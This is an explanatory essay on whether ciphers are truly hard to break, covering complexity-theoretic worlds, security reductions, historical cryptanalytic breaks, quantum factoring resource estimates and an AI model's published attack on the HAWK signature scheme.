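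Lenstra pointed out in *Integer Programming and Cryptography* (1984) that Shamir had solved only knapsacks with the hidden pattern, and that the general problem still appeared intractable. This corrected a *Scientific American* report that Shamir had solved the knapsack problem. Shamir's attack did not work on every key, but a cipher is useless once an attacker can find most of its keys. Ernest Brickell later broke the version that disguised the weights several times.

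There was also a theoretical reason to doubt that breaking the cipher was as hard as solving the general problem. According to Odlyzko, Gilles Brassard showed, roughly, that breaking a public-key cipher cannot be as hard as an NP-complete problem unless NP equals co-NP, the class of problems in which a "no" answer has a quick proof. A ciphertext has only one correct decryption, so the private key provides a quick proof of either answer to a question such as "is the first bit a 1?". NP-complete problems seem to have quick proofs only for "yes", and few theorists expect the two classes to be equal.

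Before his attack, Shamir had written in *On the Cryptocomplexity of Knapsack Systems* that analysing knapsack ciphers required a complexity theory "less worst-case oriented". The theory of average-case hardness meets that need by specifying how instances are generated and defining a problem as hard if every efficient algorithm fails on a substantial share of them. Encryption also requires that every efficient algorithm fail on nearly all the keys the software generates, and that whoever makes a key know its solution.

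### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, each consistent with everything proved so far. To compare them, he invented a Professor Grouse, who told the young Carl Friedrich Gauss's class to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss finished too quickly, and Grouse wants revenge. Grouse needs a problem that Gauss cannot solve but whose answer he can show to the class. He represents someone with a key, while Gauss represents an eavesdropper.

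In Algorithmica, P equals NP or something equally useful is true. Gauss can turn any method of checking an answer into a method of finding it, so Grouse cannot set a problem that Gauss fails to solve. Every cipher with a short key fails, and keeping its design secret does not help, because a program can work out the design from a few samples. People can prove who they are only by physical measurements. Computers can also find proofs of theorems and ideal chip designs almost automatically.

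In Heuristica, hard problems exist, but finding one takes about as long as solving it. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that Gauss cannot solve in a day. Encryption is no more secure than in Algorithmica, because attackers will usually spend far more time on a message than its users will.

Pessiland has plenty of hard problems but no one-way functions. Grouse can easily stump Gauss, but he cannot solve the problems himself. Encryption needs a problem that the owner of a key can solve and a thief cannot, so these problems are of no use for it. Impagliazzo calls this the worst of all possible worlds, because people get neither the fast algorithms of Algorithmica nor encryption based on hard problems.

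In Minicrypt, one-way functions exist but public-key encryption does not. Grouse picks an *x*, computes *f*(*x*), and challenges Gauss to reverse it. Symmetric encryption works because people can use any one-way function to build a generator that stretches a short random key into a long string that no efficient algorithm can tell from random. They can then use this string like a one-time pad. Digital signatures work too, but two people who have never shared a secret cannot agree on one while others listen.

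In Cryptomania, Grouse and his favourite pupil can talk aloud in front of the class and settle on a problem that both can answer and Gauss cannot. Impagliazzo thought the real world looked most like Cryptomania, but he called the existence of public-key encryption "fragile at best".

The one-time pad works in all five, because its proof makes no assumption about computation.

Impagliazzo assumed that the people in each world know every algorithm that exists there. The worlds therefore differ in which efficient algorithms exist, not in which ones people have found. We may live in Minicrypt, or even Algorithmica, and still use public-key encryption successfully because nobody has found the algorithms that would break it. A superintelligent attacker would be more likely than humans to find them.

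Losing public-key encryption would force large changes, but people could still communicate securely. An AI Frontiers essay suggests that users of messaging apps could exchange keys in person by scanning a code on each other's phones. For websites, a trusted company could give each customer a key on a physical card, as mobile networks do with SIM cards, and issue fresh keys for each visit. That company could read everything, and a government could order it to do so. The essay therefore suggests splitting the job among several providers in different countries, for example five, so that at least three would have to cooperate to reconstruct a key. Schneier makes a similar suggestion and points out that Kerberos, a login system from the 1980s, and the GSM mobile phone standard already worked with symmetric keys alone.

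### What a security reduction proves

Cryptographers often call a cipher "provably secure" when they have a reduction, a proof that anyone who can break the cipher can also solve some well-known problem. Michael Rabin's public-key cipher of 1979 has a simple reduction. The public key is a number *N*, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by *N*. To decrypt it, the key's owner uses the primes to take the square root.

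Suppose a program can find these square roots without the primes. To factor *N* = 77, you pick a random number, say 10. Its square, 100, leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77, and you give 23 to the program. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave 23, namely 10, 32, 45 and 67. Nothing in the input shows which one you started with, so half the time the program will return 32 or 45. Subtracting 10 gives 22, which shares the factor 11 with 77, or 35, which shares the factor 7. If the program returns 10 or 67, you try another number. You can therefore factor *N* in a few attempts with any program that breaks Rabin's cipher. Nobody has proved the same for RSA, so there might be a way to break RSA without factoring.

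The reduction rules out any trick that breaks Rabin's cipher without also making factoring easier, but it doesn't show that factoring is hard. It is still useful against a superintelligent attacker because reviewers can concentrate on one problem, factoring.

It also covers only the kind of attack that the proof describes. If an attacker persuades the owner of a Rabin key to decrypt 23 and reveal the result, the owner has supplied what the program would have, and the attacker learns the primes. Modern designs come with proofs of security against attackers who can obtain such decryptions, but those proofs do not cover attacks on the owner's device, such as a virus on a phone.

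Reductions can be too inefficient to give much assurance at real key sizes. Suppose a reduction multiplies the work by 2^60. An attack on the cipher that takes 2^70 steps would then give a way to solve the underlying problem in 2^130 steps. If the best known method for that problem already takes 2^128 steps, the reduction doesn't rule out the attack, because the attack wouldn't give a faster method.

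The assumptions behind a proof also matter. In *The Cryptographic Security of Compact Knapsacks (Preliminary Report)*, Shamir showed that, under certain assumptions, finding the hidden trapdoors in Merkle–Hellman knapsacks is as hard as solving general knapsacks. He later broke the cipher himself.

Lattice schemes have a stronger type of reduction, which addresses the problem that made the knapsack cipher insecure. Miklós Ajtai showed in 1996 that an algorithm that solves random instances of a certain lattice problem could also be used to find fairly short vectors in every lattice, including the hardest ones. A lattice repeats the same cell, like a tiled floor. Starting from any lattice, Ajtai's method picks short random vectors and records where each one lands within a cell. With the right amount of randomness, these positions are spread almost evenly whatever the lattice, so together they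 form a random instance. The algorithm's solution gives a combination of the vectors that lands almost exactly on a lattice point, which yields a shorter lattice vector than those already known. Repeating this gives shorter and shorter ones.

Ajtai proved that if approximating short vectors is hard for even some lattices, then random instances of his problem are also hard to solve. Oded Regev proved a similar result for Learning With Errors in 2005, although his reduction needs a quantum computer.

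However, nobody has proved that lattice problems are hard, even for the worst lattices. Odlyzko wrote that finding the shortest vector in a lattice "appears to be quite hard, although there is no proof that it is". The approximate versions used in these reductions are probably not NP-complete, because if they were, NP would equal co-NP. The reductions also lose so much efficiency that they guarantee almost nothing at the key sizes in use, so designers choose those sizes based on the best known attacks. The ciphers that most people are adopting use structured lattices for speed. Their reductions assume only that problems are hard for the worst lattices with the same symmetry, so an attack that exploits the symmetry could break these ciphers even if it didn't work on general lattices.

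### Whether intelligence can beat a hard problem

Pebblebed's 2025 essay *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* argues that people worry too much about superintelligence because they imagine a mind that can solve any problem. Complexity theory classifies problems by considering every possible way to solve them, so a hard problem is hard for any program, however clever. The essay says that cryptographers build ciphers on such problems and suggests building barriers around AI in the same way.

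The argument is valid for computational hardness, but nobody knows how computationally hard it is to break any cipher in use. According to the essay, P versus NP is open, but all serious researchers expect P to differ from NP. They may well be right, but P also differs from NP in the hypothetical worlds Heuristica and Pessiland, where no cipher with a short key is safe. One of the essay's three examples of a hard problem is packing a bag with the most valuable items it can hold, and Merkle and Hellman built their cipher on a special case of that problem.

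NP-complete problems are also easier in practice than the essay suggests. Computational Complexity notes that programs now solve many large instances of satisfiability and the travelling salesman problem, while ciphers remain unbroken, as if "only the problems we want to be hard are hard". It tentatively suggests that ciphers leave a learning program no structure to find, but calls the question "a big mystery".

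### Decades of failed attacks

Another common argument for trusting RSA and AES is that many clever people have tried to break them and failed. Impagliazzo wrote in 1995 that confidence that factoring and the related discrete logarithm problem are hard came from "our ignorance of any good method" after more than twenty years of intense research. He added that the known algorithms had improved vastly over that time, and he saw no reason to think they would stop improving. RSA has now survived for nearly fifty years, and AES for over twenty-five.

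How strongly the failure to find a fast attack on a cipher suggests that none exists depends on how likely researchers were to find one. Suppose, for illustration, that there was an even chance that a fast attack existed, and that decades of research would have found it 80% of the time. After decades of failure, the chance that one exists drops to 17%. If research would have found it only 30% of the time, the chance is still 41%. Human failure is therefore good evidence against attacks that human mathematicians could easily find, but much weaker evidence against attacks that would take a far better mathematician to find. Some successful attacks may also be missing from the public record, because intelligence agencies tend to keep theirs secret.

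Agreement among experts has the same weakness. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI claimed in October 2026 that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the field had long accepted and which is stronger than the claim that P differs from NP. The article adds that no outside expert had yet validated the proof.

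AI can supply the missing evidence in either direction. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who wrote in July that this was the perfect time for AI to get good at breaking ciphers, because the world is now choosing its post-quantum replacements. If the problems underlying those replacements survive AI attacks, people will have better reasons to trust them. Green made an exception for two cases: AI undermines all of the hard problems, or the real world is Minicrypt.

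### Why symmetric encryption looks safer

Many theorists would be much less surprised to lose public-key encryption than to lose all encryption. AI Frontiers reports a broad consensus that the real world is either Minicrypt or Cryptomania.

If secure public-key encryption is possible, then one-way functions exist, and these are enough to build secure symmetric encryption. Nobody has proved the reverse, that secure symmetric encryption makes public-key encryption possible, and there is some evidence against it. In the 1970s Merkle worked out how strangers could agree on a secret using any good one-way function. One person publishes a million puzzles, each taking a million steps to solve and containing a label and a key. The other person solves one at random and announces its label, and they both use the key that goes with it. An eavesdropper has to solve about half a million puzzles to find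 the right one.

The eavesdropper's work is therefore roughly the square of the users' work. To force an attacker to do 2^128 steps, each user would have to do about 2^64, which is far too much for a visit to a bank's website. Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich showed in 1989 that if a method runs the one-way function without relying on its internal structure, an eavesdropper never needs to run the function more than some fixed power of the number of times the users do. Real public-key encryption avoids this limit by using functions with special structure, such as multiplication of primes.

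The owner of a private key needs that structure to decrypt messages that anyone can encrypt, and the public key, which the attacker has, contains traces of it. Shamir used such traces to attack the knapsack cipher. A symmetric cipher needs no public key, so its designers can scramble the data in any way that the receiver can reverse with the same secret key. There are many ways to do this, and it would be surprising if one method broke them all.

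Schneier's remark about mathematically gifted aliens rests on this difference. He thought they might break all of public-key encryption, which he described as number theory, but not every symmetric cipher, because symmetric ciphers are so easy to make longer and more complicated. His example was AES with a 512-bit key and 128 rounds of scrambling, while the standard versions have 10 to 14 rounds. Adding one bit to a symmetric key doubles the work of searching for it, but doubling the length of an RSA key makes an attack by a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm only about eight times harder.

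Schneier's judgement is about what he can imagine. The scrambling that makes AES hard to attack also makes it hard to prove anything about AES. Lattice schemes have a structure that mathematicians can use to prove reductions. AES has no comparable reduction to a simpler problem, and people trust it because it has resisted the attacks they have tried.

The theoretical case also supports symmetric encryption in general more than it supports AES. One-way functions could exist even if AES had a fatal flaw. Users could then switch to a different symmetric cipher, or to one with many more rounds, but an attacker who had recorded their old AES traffic could still decrypt it.

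## How ciphers fell to human cryptanalysts

Nobody can calculate how much faster the best possible attack on a cipher is than the best known one, but past discoveries let us estimate a minimum. If someone finds an attack a thousand times faster than the previous best, the gap before the discovery was at least a thousandfold. Factoring has the longest public record because mathematicians have published forecasts about it, and then beaten them, for half a century.

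### The 129-digit number

In August 1977 the *Scientific American* columnist Martin Gardner, in *A new kind of cipher that would take millions of years*, set his readers a challenge from the inventors of RSA. They had encrypted an English sentence using a 129-digit number, now called RSA-129, and would pay $100 to the first person to decrypt it. The column also contained Rivest's estimate that factoring a number of 125 or 126 digits would take about 40 quadrillion years. People often apply this figure to RSA-129, which is larger. Gardner added that the inventors had no proof that a fast method did not exist, though they thought the chance of one "extremely remote".

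The 129-digit RSA challenge number published in 1977 was factored 17 years later. In *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, Atkins, Graff and colleagues describe how about 600 volunteers with more than 1,600 machines did most of the computation in under 220 days. They used the quadratic sieve, which relies on the same fact as the reduction for Rabin's cipher: two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the number being factored often reveal one of its factors.

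The number 1,649 can be factored by finding two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by it. The square of 41 leaves 32, and the square of 43 leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product, 6,400, is 80 squared. The product of 41 and 43 leaves 114, so 114 and 80 have squares with the same remainder. Their difference, 34, shares the factor 17 with 1,649. For RSA-129, the volunteers collected 8.4 million remainders that split almost entirely into small primes, and a parallel computer spent 45 hours finding combinations that multiply to a square. The first three combinations failed, but the fourth gave the two primes, which decrypted the message to "The magic words are squeamish ossifrage".

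Rivest had not underrated computers. His estimate assumed a machine that could multiply two 125-digit numbers and take the remainder in a billionth of a second, which Atkins and colleagues thought barely feasible even in 1994. It would have been several hundred times as fast as all the volunteers' machines together. On that same machine, they calculated, the newer elliptic curve method would probably factor RSA-129 in two months. That is 240 quadrillion times faster than Rivest's estimate, and all of the gain comes from better algorithms. The quadratic sieve might have needed less than a day. (Rivest could not remember how he got his figure. The team suspected that he had miscounted the zeros and should have said 4 quadrillion years, which hardly changes the comparison.)

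Better hardware contributed much less. A computer running a million instructions a second, about the speed of a large minicomputer in 1977, would have needed 4,000 to 6,000 years to factor the number with the quadratic sieve. Together, the volunteers' machines were about 8,000 times as fast as one such computer.

Much of the fall in the estimated time to break RSA-129 came almost at once. In their full 1978 paper, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman estimated the work of factoring with a formula for Richard Schroeppel's method. For RSA-129, the formula gives about 6 × 10^17 operations, which would take 20 years on Rivest's hypothetical machine.

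The quadratic sieve was already giving way to the number field sieve. Sieving works best when the remainders are small, because small numbers are more likely to split into small primes. The number field sieve works in two number systems at once, which keeps the numbers that have to split much smaller. If *N* is the number to factor, the main terms of the two costs are

quadratic sieve: exp(√(ln *N* · ln ln *N*))

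number field sieve: exp(1.923 · (ln *N*)^(1/3) · (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

In 1994 Atkins and colleagues expected that factoring a 512-bit number with their own program would take at least 500,000 "mips years". A mips year is the work a computer does in a year at a million instructions a second. According to *The RSA Challenge*, the 512-bit number RSA-155 was factored in August 1999. The factoring used the number field sieve and took only about 8,000 mips years.

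For a 2,048-bit key, Pollard's rho method, probably the fastest method with a published analysis in 1977, takes about 2^513 steps. The formulas above give 2^146 for the quadratic sieve and 2^117 for the number field sieve, though these figures are rough because both formulas omit a factor that nobody knows exactly. In about fifteen years, the number of steps in the best known attack on the same problem fell by hundreds of powers of two. Over the next three decades, people improved the details but found no general method for ordinary computers whose step count grows much more slowly with key size. This could be because the number field sieve is close to the best possible method or because human mathematicians ran out of ideas, and the record fits both explanations.

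### Shor's algorithm and the shrinking quantum computer

Shor found a far faster way to factor numbers on a quantum computer. His algorithm finds where a sequence starts to repeat. To factor 77, for example, take the remainders when powers of 2 are divided by 77. They begin 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 51 and reach 1 at the 30th power, after which they repeat. The 15th power leaves 43, so 43² also leaves 1. This means that 77 divides 43² − 1, which equals 42 × 44. The factors 7 and 11 can then be found by computing the greatest common divisors of 77 with 42 and 44.

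For RSA-2048, the number of steps before the sequence repeats can be hundreds of digits long, too many for an ordinary computer to run through. A quantum computer starts with a combination of all the exponents up to some large limit and computes the remainders for the whole combination. Measuring the result leaves only the exponents that give one particular remainder, and these are spaced one repeat apart. An operation called the quantum Fourier transform then makes their weights add up at frequencies that match the spacing and cancel out elsewhere. A final measurement gives one of those frequencies, from which an ordinary computer can usually work out the spacing. If the attempt fails, the attacker tries again.

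There is little doubt that Shor's algorithm would work on a large enough quantum computer. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) uses a language that lets a computer check proofs to set out the steps from finding the repeat to recovering the factors. It is less certain that such a machine can be built, because physical qubits make errors so often that each logical qubit needs hundreds or thousands of them.

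Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that a quantum computer would need 20 million physical qubits for the attack. They assumed a flat grid in which each qubit interacts only with its neighbours, one error in every thousand operations, and a microsecond for each round of error correction. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, used the same assumptions and reduced the estimate to about 900,000, which he rounded up to a million. The attack would take about nine runs of 12 hours each, or five days in all.

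Researchers had widely assumed that factoring an *n*-bit number takes at least *n* logical qubits, because the arithmetic seemed to need a register that long. Part of the saving came in 2024, when Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher showed how to do it with little more than half as many by computing only an approximation of each remainder. Their method took about 2 trillion of the most resource-intensive operations, which Gidney reduced to 6.5 billion. He also stored idle qubits about three times as densely. None of this required better hardware, and a superintelligent attacker could do this kind of work without building anything.

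Estimates published in 2026 go lower by assuming different hardware. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) proposes using half a million atoms as qubits. The Pinnacle design uses denser error-correcting codes, and *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) lists a version of it with 98,000 qubits. However, each qubit must connect to ten others, and *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that such a device might be harder to build than a larger one with simpler wiring. The lowest figure in the table below comes from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), by a team led by researchers at Alice & Bob, a French company that develops these qubits. A cat qubit consists of photons held in an oscillator, and its design suppresses bit flips,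 one of the two main types of error.

| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Hardware | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | Flat grid | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | Same as 2019 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Pinnacle, 2026 | Ten connections per qubit | 98,000 | 1 month |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, 2026 | Cat qubits with no bit flips | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

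Nobody has a quantum computer close to what any of these estimates require. According to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*, the largest array of qubits holds 6,100 atoms and is not a working computer. The cat-qubit estimate assumes a qubit goes 100 years without a bit flip, but the company has reported an average of 44 minutes. If a bit flipped about every hour, the attack would need about 45,000 cat qubits. Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, points out that the million-qubit estimate assumes a chip with no defective qubits.

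Gidney sees no way to cut his qubit estimate another tenfold under the same assumptions. Researchers had been just as sure that *n* qubits were the minimum, and he does not rely on his own judgement. He supports phasing out vulnerable systems after 2030, writing, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow."

### Sudden collapses

Factoring became easier over decades through a series of published advances, but SIKE, a post-quantum method for agreeing on a key, collapsed within weeks. Its secret was a route through an enormous network of elliptic curves, an idea David Jao and Luca De Feo had proposed in 2011. NIST moved SIKE into the fourth round of its post-quantum competition in July 2022, and at the end of that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published the attack that broke it.

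SIKE's public keys included where the secret route sends certain points, so that both users could reach the same secret. Castryck and Decru combined those points with a theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997. The first version of their attack broke the smallest standard keys in about an hour on one processor core. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, cites a later time of ten minutes and a follow-up attack that broke much larger keys in 11 seconds. The smallest keys were meant to be as hard to break as AES-128, but ten minutes on one core is only about 2^41 clock cycles.

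Kani's theorem, the main ingredient of the attack, was already 14 years old when Jao and De Feo proposed their method, but the attack required someone who knew both subjects to connect them. An AI that has read the whole mathematical literature might be unusually good at making such connections. The underlying problem, finding the route without the extra points, is still unbroken, and other schemes rely on it.

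Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, lasted longer. To forge a signature, an attacker must solve many quadratic equations in many unknowns. The key's owner can solve them easily by knowing their hidden layered structure. Rainbow was a finalist in NIST's competition when Ward Beullens showed in 2022 that a laptop could recover a key of the smallest size in 53 hours on average. SFLASH, an earlier scheme based on similar equations, was broken in 2007, four years after a European project recommended it. After a few minutes of preparation, an attacker could forge an SFLASH signature in about a second.

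Users of the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 had more warning. Software signs a document's short fingerprint, which the hash function computes, instead of the whole document. If an attacker can make a harmless document and a harmful one with the same fingerprint, called a collision, they can get the harmless one signed and move the signature to the other. MD5, which Rivest published in 1992, has 128-bit fingerprints, so finding a collision should take about 2^64 attempts. Researchers found weaknesses in its inner workings in 1993 and 1996. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced full collisions in about an hour on a large server, and within a few years an ordinary computer could do it in seconds.

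SHA-1, an NSA design from 1995, produces 160-bit fingerprints, so finding a collision should take about 2^80 attempts. In 2005, Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu published an attack that they estimated would take 2^69. Nobody produced a collision until 2017, when Google and the Dutch research institute CWI made one with about 2^63 computations. Wang's method follows differences between two messages through the function, which makes it hard to accept Ben-Sasson's remark that hash functions "have no structure", at least for the older ones. Still, nobody has published a practical way to find an input that produces a given MD5 or SHA-1 fingerprint.

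### How many new ciphers fail

NIST's post-quantum competition is a better sample for judging how often ciphers fail than a list of famous breaks, because a writer can fill such a list with the worst cases. NIST posted all 69 complete submissions in 2017, before anyone knew which would fail. By November 2023, Bernstein counted 33 of them (48%) as broken. He called a submission broken if the literature showed that its smallest version was easier to attack than AES-128, and he gave unclear cases the benefit of the doubt. He treated the attack as demonstrated for 20 of the 33. The other 13 rest on published estimates, and in the mildest case the submission falls only 7 bits short of the target.

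Public review helped less than one might hope. Cryptanalysts later broke 12 of the 48 submissions that had survived the first round unbroken. NIST kept 28 of those 48 for the second round, and 10 of the 28 were broken, compared with 2 of the 20 that it dropped. Bernstein suggests that NIST may have preferred fast designs and that fast designs may be weaker. He also allows that cryptanalysts may work harder on whatever NIST selects, in which case some of the dropped designs remain unbroken because few people tried to break them. Bernstein had submitted designs himself and is a persistent critic of NIST, but anyone can check his count against the attacks he lists.

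The failures were not independent, since one improved attack broke four submissions built on the same family of codes. A large part of the internet is now moving to structured lattices and faces a similar risk, because one good idea about lattices could affect all of it.

So far, lattice schemes have mostly lost strength a little at a time. The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), also by Bernstein, describes a 2010 proposal to use lattices of 256 dimensions, which its designers said would take 2^150 operations to break. Many small improvements in attacks together refuted this, and designers moved to much larger lattices. Papers from October 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 each claimed to remove a few more bits of security. Bernstein wrote the post during a dispute over a standard that would use a lattice scheme alone. He wants an elliptic-curve scheme alongside it,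 so that an attacker has to break both. That would protect traffic against a new lattice attack only while nobody has a large quantum computer.

### AES after 25 years

The best published attack on all ten rounds of AES-128 is only about four times faster than exhaustive search. Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger published it in 2011. It still tries every key, but it groups the keys so that many trials share part of their work. This reduces the total work from 2^128 encryptions to about 2^126, but the attacker also needs the key's owner to decrypt about 2^88 blocks of the attacker's choosing. For AES-256, the same method reduces the work from 2^256 encryptions to about 2^254.4.

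Cryptanalysts measure the security margin of AES-128 by attacking versions with fewer than its ten rounds of scrambling. By 2000 they could attack seven rounds slightly faster than exhaustive search. By 2013 a seven-round attack took only about 2^99 steps, but attacks still reached only seven rounds. In 2009 Alex Biryukov and Dmitry Khovratovich found an attack on the full AES-256 that takes about 2^100 steps. It works only if the attacker can get data encrypted under several keys that differ in ways the attacker has chosen, which properly designed software never allows.

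This is a much better record than that of any public-key method, and it agrees with the theoretical reasons for expecting symmetric ciphers to last longer. But AES was selected over 14 other designs in a competition, and if it had been broken early, some other cipher would now have the clean record. An earlier analysis that Bernstein cites used that competition to estimate that a new submission has about a one-in-three chance of a public break within a year.

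Bernstein also describes a model in which every cipher can be broken given a long enough search for an attack. Every broken cipher fits this model, and so does every unbroken one, because perhaps nobody has searched long enough. He notes that it is hard to get a testable prediction from the model. The opposite view, that AES has no shortcut, is similarly hard to test until someone finds one.

### Sixteen years of secrecy

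One secret method of attack, which worked on ciphers like DES, did eventually become public.

In July 1990, Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* presented a method that broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. The method was faster than exhaustive search on versions with up to 15 of the full 16 rounds. The attacker obtains encryptions of pairs of messages and tracks the difference between the two messages in each pair. DES mixes in the key by flipping some of the message's bits. The same bits are flipped in both messages, so the places where they differ stay the same, and the attacker can follow the difference without knowing the key.

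The data then passes through small lookup tables, which turn six bits into four. The tables change the difference between two inputs, but some output differences are more likely than others. In the first table, 32 pairs of inputs differ by the pattern 110100, and eight of those pairs give outputs that differ by 0010. If every output difference were equally likely, only two would. An attacker links likely changes like this one across the rounds and encrypts a great many pairs. When a pair comes out with the predicted difference, it probably followed the predicted path, which reveals bits of the key.

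The designers of DES had known about this attack since 1974. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Don Coppersmith (1994) revealed that his team at IBM called it the "T attack" and had built the tables to resist it. One rule was that no input difference could lead to the same output difference in more than eight of the 32 pairs. They also arranged the wiring so that any difference had to pass through many tables. As a result, the attack on full DES needs about 2^47 chosen messages, over 10^15 bytes, all encrypted by the key's owner. EFF's machine later found DES keys by trying them one by one, which needs almost no data.

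After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its design rules secret because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked on many other ciphers. Some outsiders suspected that the secrecy hid a weakness. Coppersmith wanted to end that suspicion and admitted to strong opinions on the subject, but the tables support his account because they resist the attack much better than random tables would.

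Other designers did not know to defend against this method. The Japanese telephone company NTT published a cipher called FEAL in the late 1980s, and cryptanalysts soon broke it with early forms of the method. Anyone at IBM or the NSA who knew the method could have attacked FEAL on the day it appeared.

Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* adds that Shamir challenged Coppersmith to say that he had found no stronger attack on DES since, and that Coppersmith did not answer. His silence doesn't show whether he had found one. More recent evidence shows that attackers can be ahead of the published research, though in a smaller way. In 2012 researchers examined Flame, a spying program on computers in the Middle East, which used an MD5 collision to pass itself off as Microsoft software. Marc Stevens, who had helped develop the public methods for making such collisions, found that Flame's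 creators had used an unpublished variant.

The published attacks on a cipher give only an upper limit on its cryptanalytic hardness, because the best attack anyone has found may be secret. SIKE's designers learned of its weakness from a paper, when few people were relying on it yet. Someone who found a similar attack on a widely used cipher and wanted to read other people's messages would have good reason to keep it secret. The victims might never find out, because decrypting recorded traffic leaves no trace on their computers.

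## AI systems' attacks on particular ciphers

In the first machine-learning attacks on ciphers, researchers trained neural networks on encrypted data. In 2019 Aron Gohr trained one to recognise the traces that a chosen difference between two messages leaves in the output of a weakened version of Speck, a small cipher from the NSA. From 2022 the SALSA project trained networks to find the secrets in small Learning With Errors problems. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) distinguishes this work from a newer approach, in which researchers give a language model a cipher's published design and ask it for an attack. The model then reads papers, writes programs and tries proofs, as a human cryptanalyst would.

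### HAWK

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced two attacks found by the language model Claude Mythos Preview. The model had already found programming errors in cryptographic software, but these attacks targeted the underlying mathematics. The more damaging one was on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST had advanced to the third round of a post-quantum competition in May. HAWK was the only lattice scheme among the nine remaining candidates (The Hacker News, 2026).

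HAWK's secret is the direction of a grid's axes. In a plane, adding and subtracting the arrows (2, 1) and (1, 1) reaches every point with whole-number coordinates. Suppose the owner hides the arrows and publishes only their squared lengths, 5 and 2, and the number 3 (2 × 1 + 1 × 1), which fixes the angle between them. Anyone can use these three numbers to calculate distances on the grid, but the numbers don't show which way the axes run. Finding the axes is easy in a plane, but a HAWK-512 key describes a grid in 1,024 dimensions. To sign a document, the owner turns the document's fingerprint into a target and finds a grid point unusually close to it, which takes little more than rounding for someone who knows the axes. Anyone can then check the distance with the published numbers.

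To keep keys small, HAWK stores the coordinates as polynomials, such as 3 + 2*x* − *x*², and treats *x*ⁿ as −1. In HAWK-512, *n* is 512. Replacing *x* with −*x* is consistent with that rule and only changes the sign of the odd powers. In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis base the attack on this replacement. Earlier attacks on similar problems had replaced *x* only with 1/*x*.

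The secret key is a small table of polynomials, *B*. Replacing *x* with −*x* throughout gives another table, *B*′. The attacker has neither, but multiplying *B* by some table *V* gives *B*′, and *V* satisfies linear equations whose coefficients all come from the public key. The solutions of those equations form a new lattice with *n* dimensions, half as many as the original, and *V* is always one of its shortest vectors. Finding *V* gives the attacker a symmetry of the original lattice, which is a way of mapping it onto itself. Nobody had known how to get this symmetry from a public key. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had already proved in *HAWK* that an attacker who knew such a symmetry could recover the key with about half as many bits of work.

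The best methods for finding short vectors in *d* dimensions take about 2^(0.292*d*) steps, so halving *d* halves the exponent. Straznickas and Weis also use Léo Ducas's method for grid-like lattices, which solves problems in about half the lattice's dimension. This method gave no advantage over the best known attack on the original lattice, but on the new lattice it reduces the largest problem for HAWK-512 from 452 dimensions to 257.

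| Version | Largest problem before | Largest problem after | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211 dimensions | 129 dimensions | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 452 dimensions | 257 dimensions | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 dimensions | 513 dimensions | 2^288 | 2^182 |

The estimates of the work needed to attack HAWK-256 come from a simpler formula that counts solving the largest problem only once. Using that formula, the paper puts the work previously needed at 2^62. The other estimates count logic gates for the whole attack. They fall by less than half because the proof allows for solving the largest problem millions of times. With a less cautious method, like the one HAWK's designers used, Straznickas and Weis estimate about 2^81 gates for HAWK-512 and 2^147 for HAWK-1024. NIST's figure for finding an AES-128 key, which HAWK-512 was supposed to match in difficulty,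 is 2^143.

The person running the experiment knew theoretical computer science but did not specialize in lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked together in an isolated environment with published papers and mathematical software. Two copies found the main idea together. The first gave up on it too early, and the second made it work. They then exchanged messages and agreed that the attack was sound. Anthropic says that finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at the prices it charges customers.

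The attack is practical against HAWK-256, a small version that the designers published as a target for cryptanalysts. The researchers recovered two secret keys and used them to make signatures that HAWK's own software accepted. SC Magazine UK's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* reports that the attack took about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Attacking HAWK-512 or HAWK-1024 this way would still take far too much computation, but the designers would have to double the key size to restore these versions' strength, and small size was much of HAWK's appeal.

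Anthropic had shared the attack with the HAWK team in June, and the team reviewed it. A cryptographer independently confirmed the result within about five hours of the public announcement, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026). The team withdrew HAWK from the competition the next morning.

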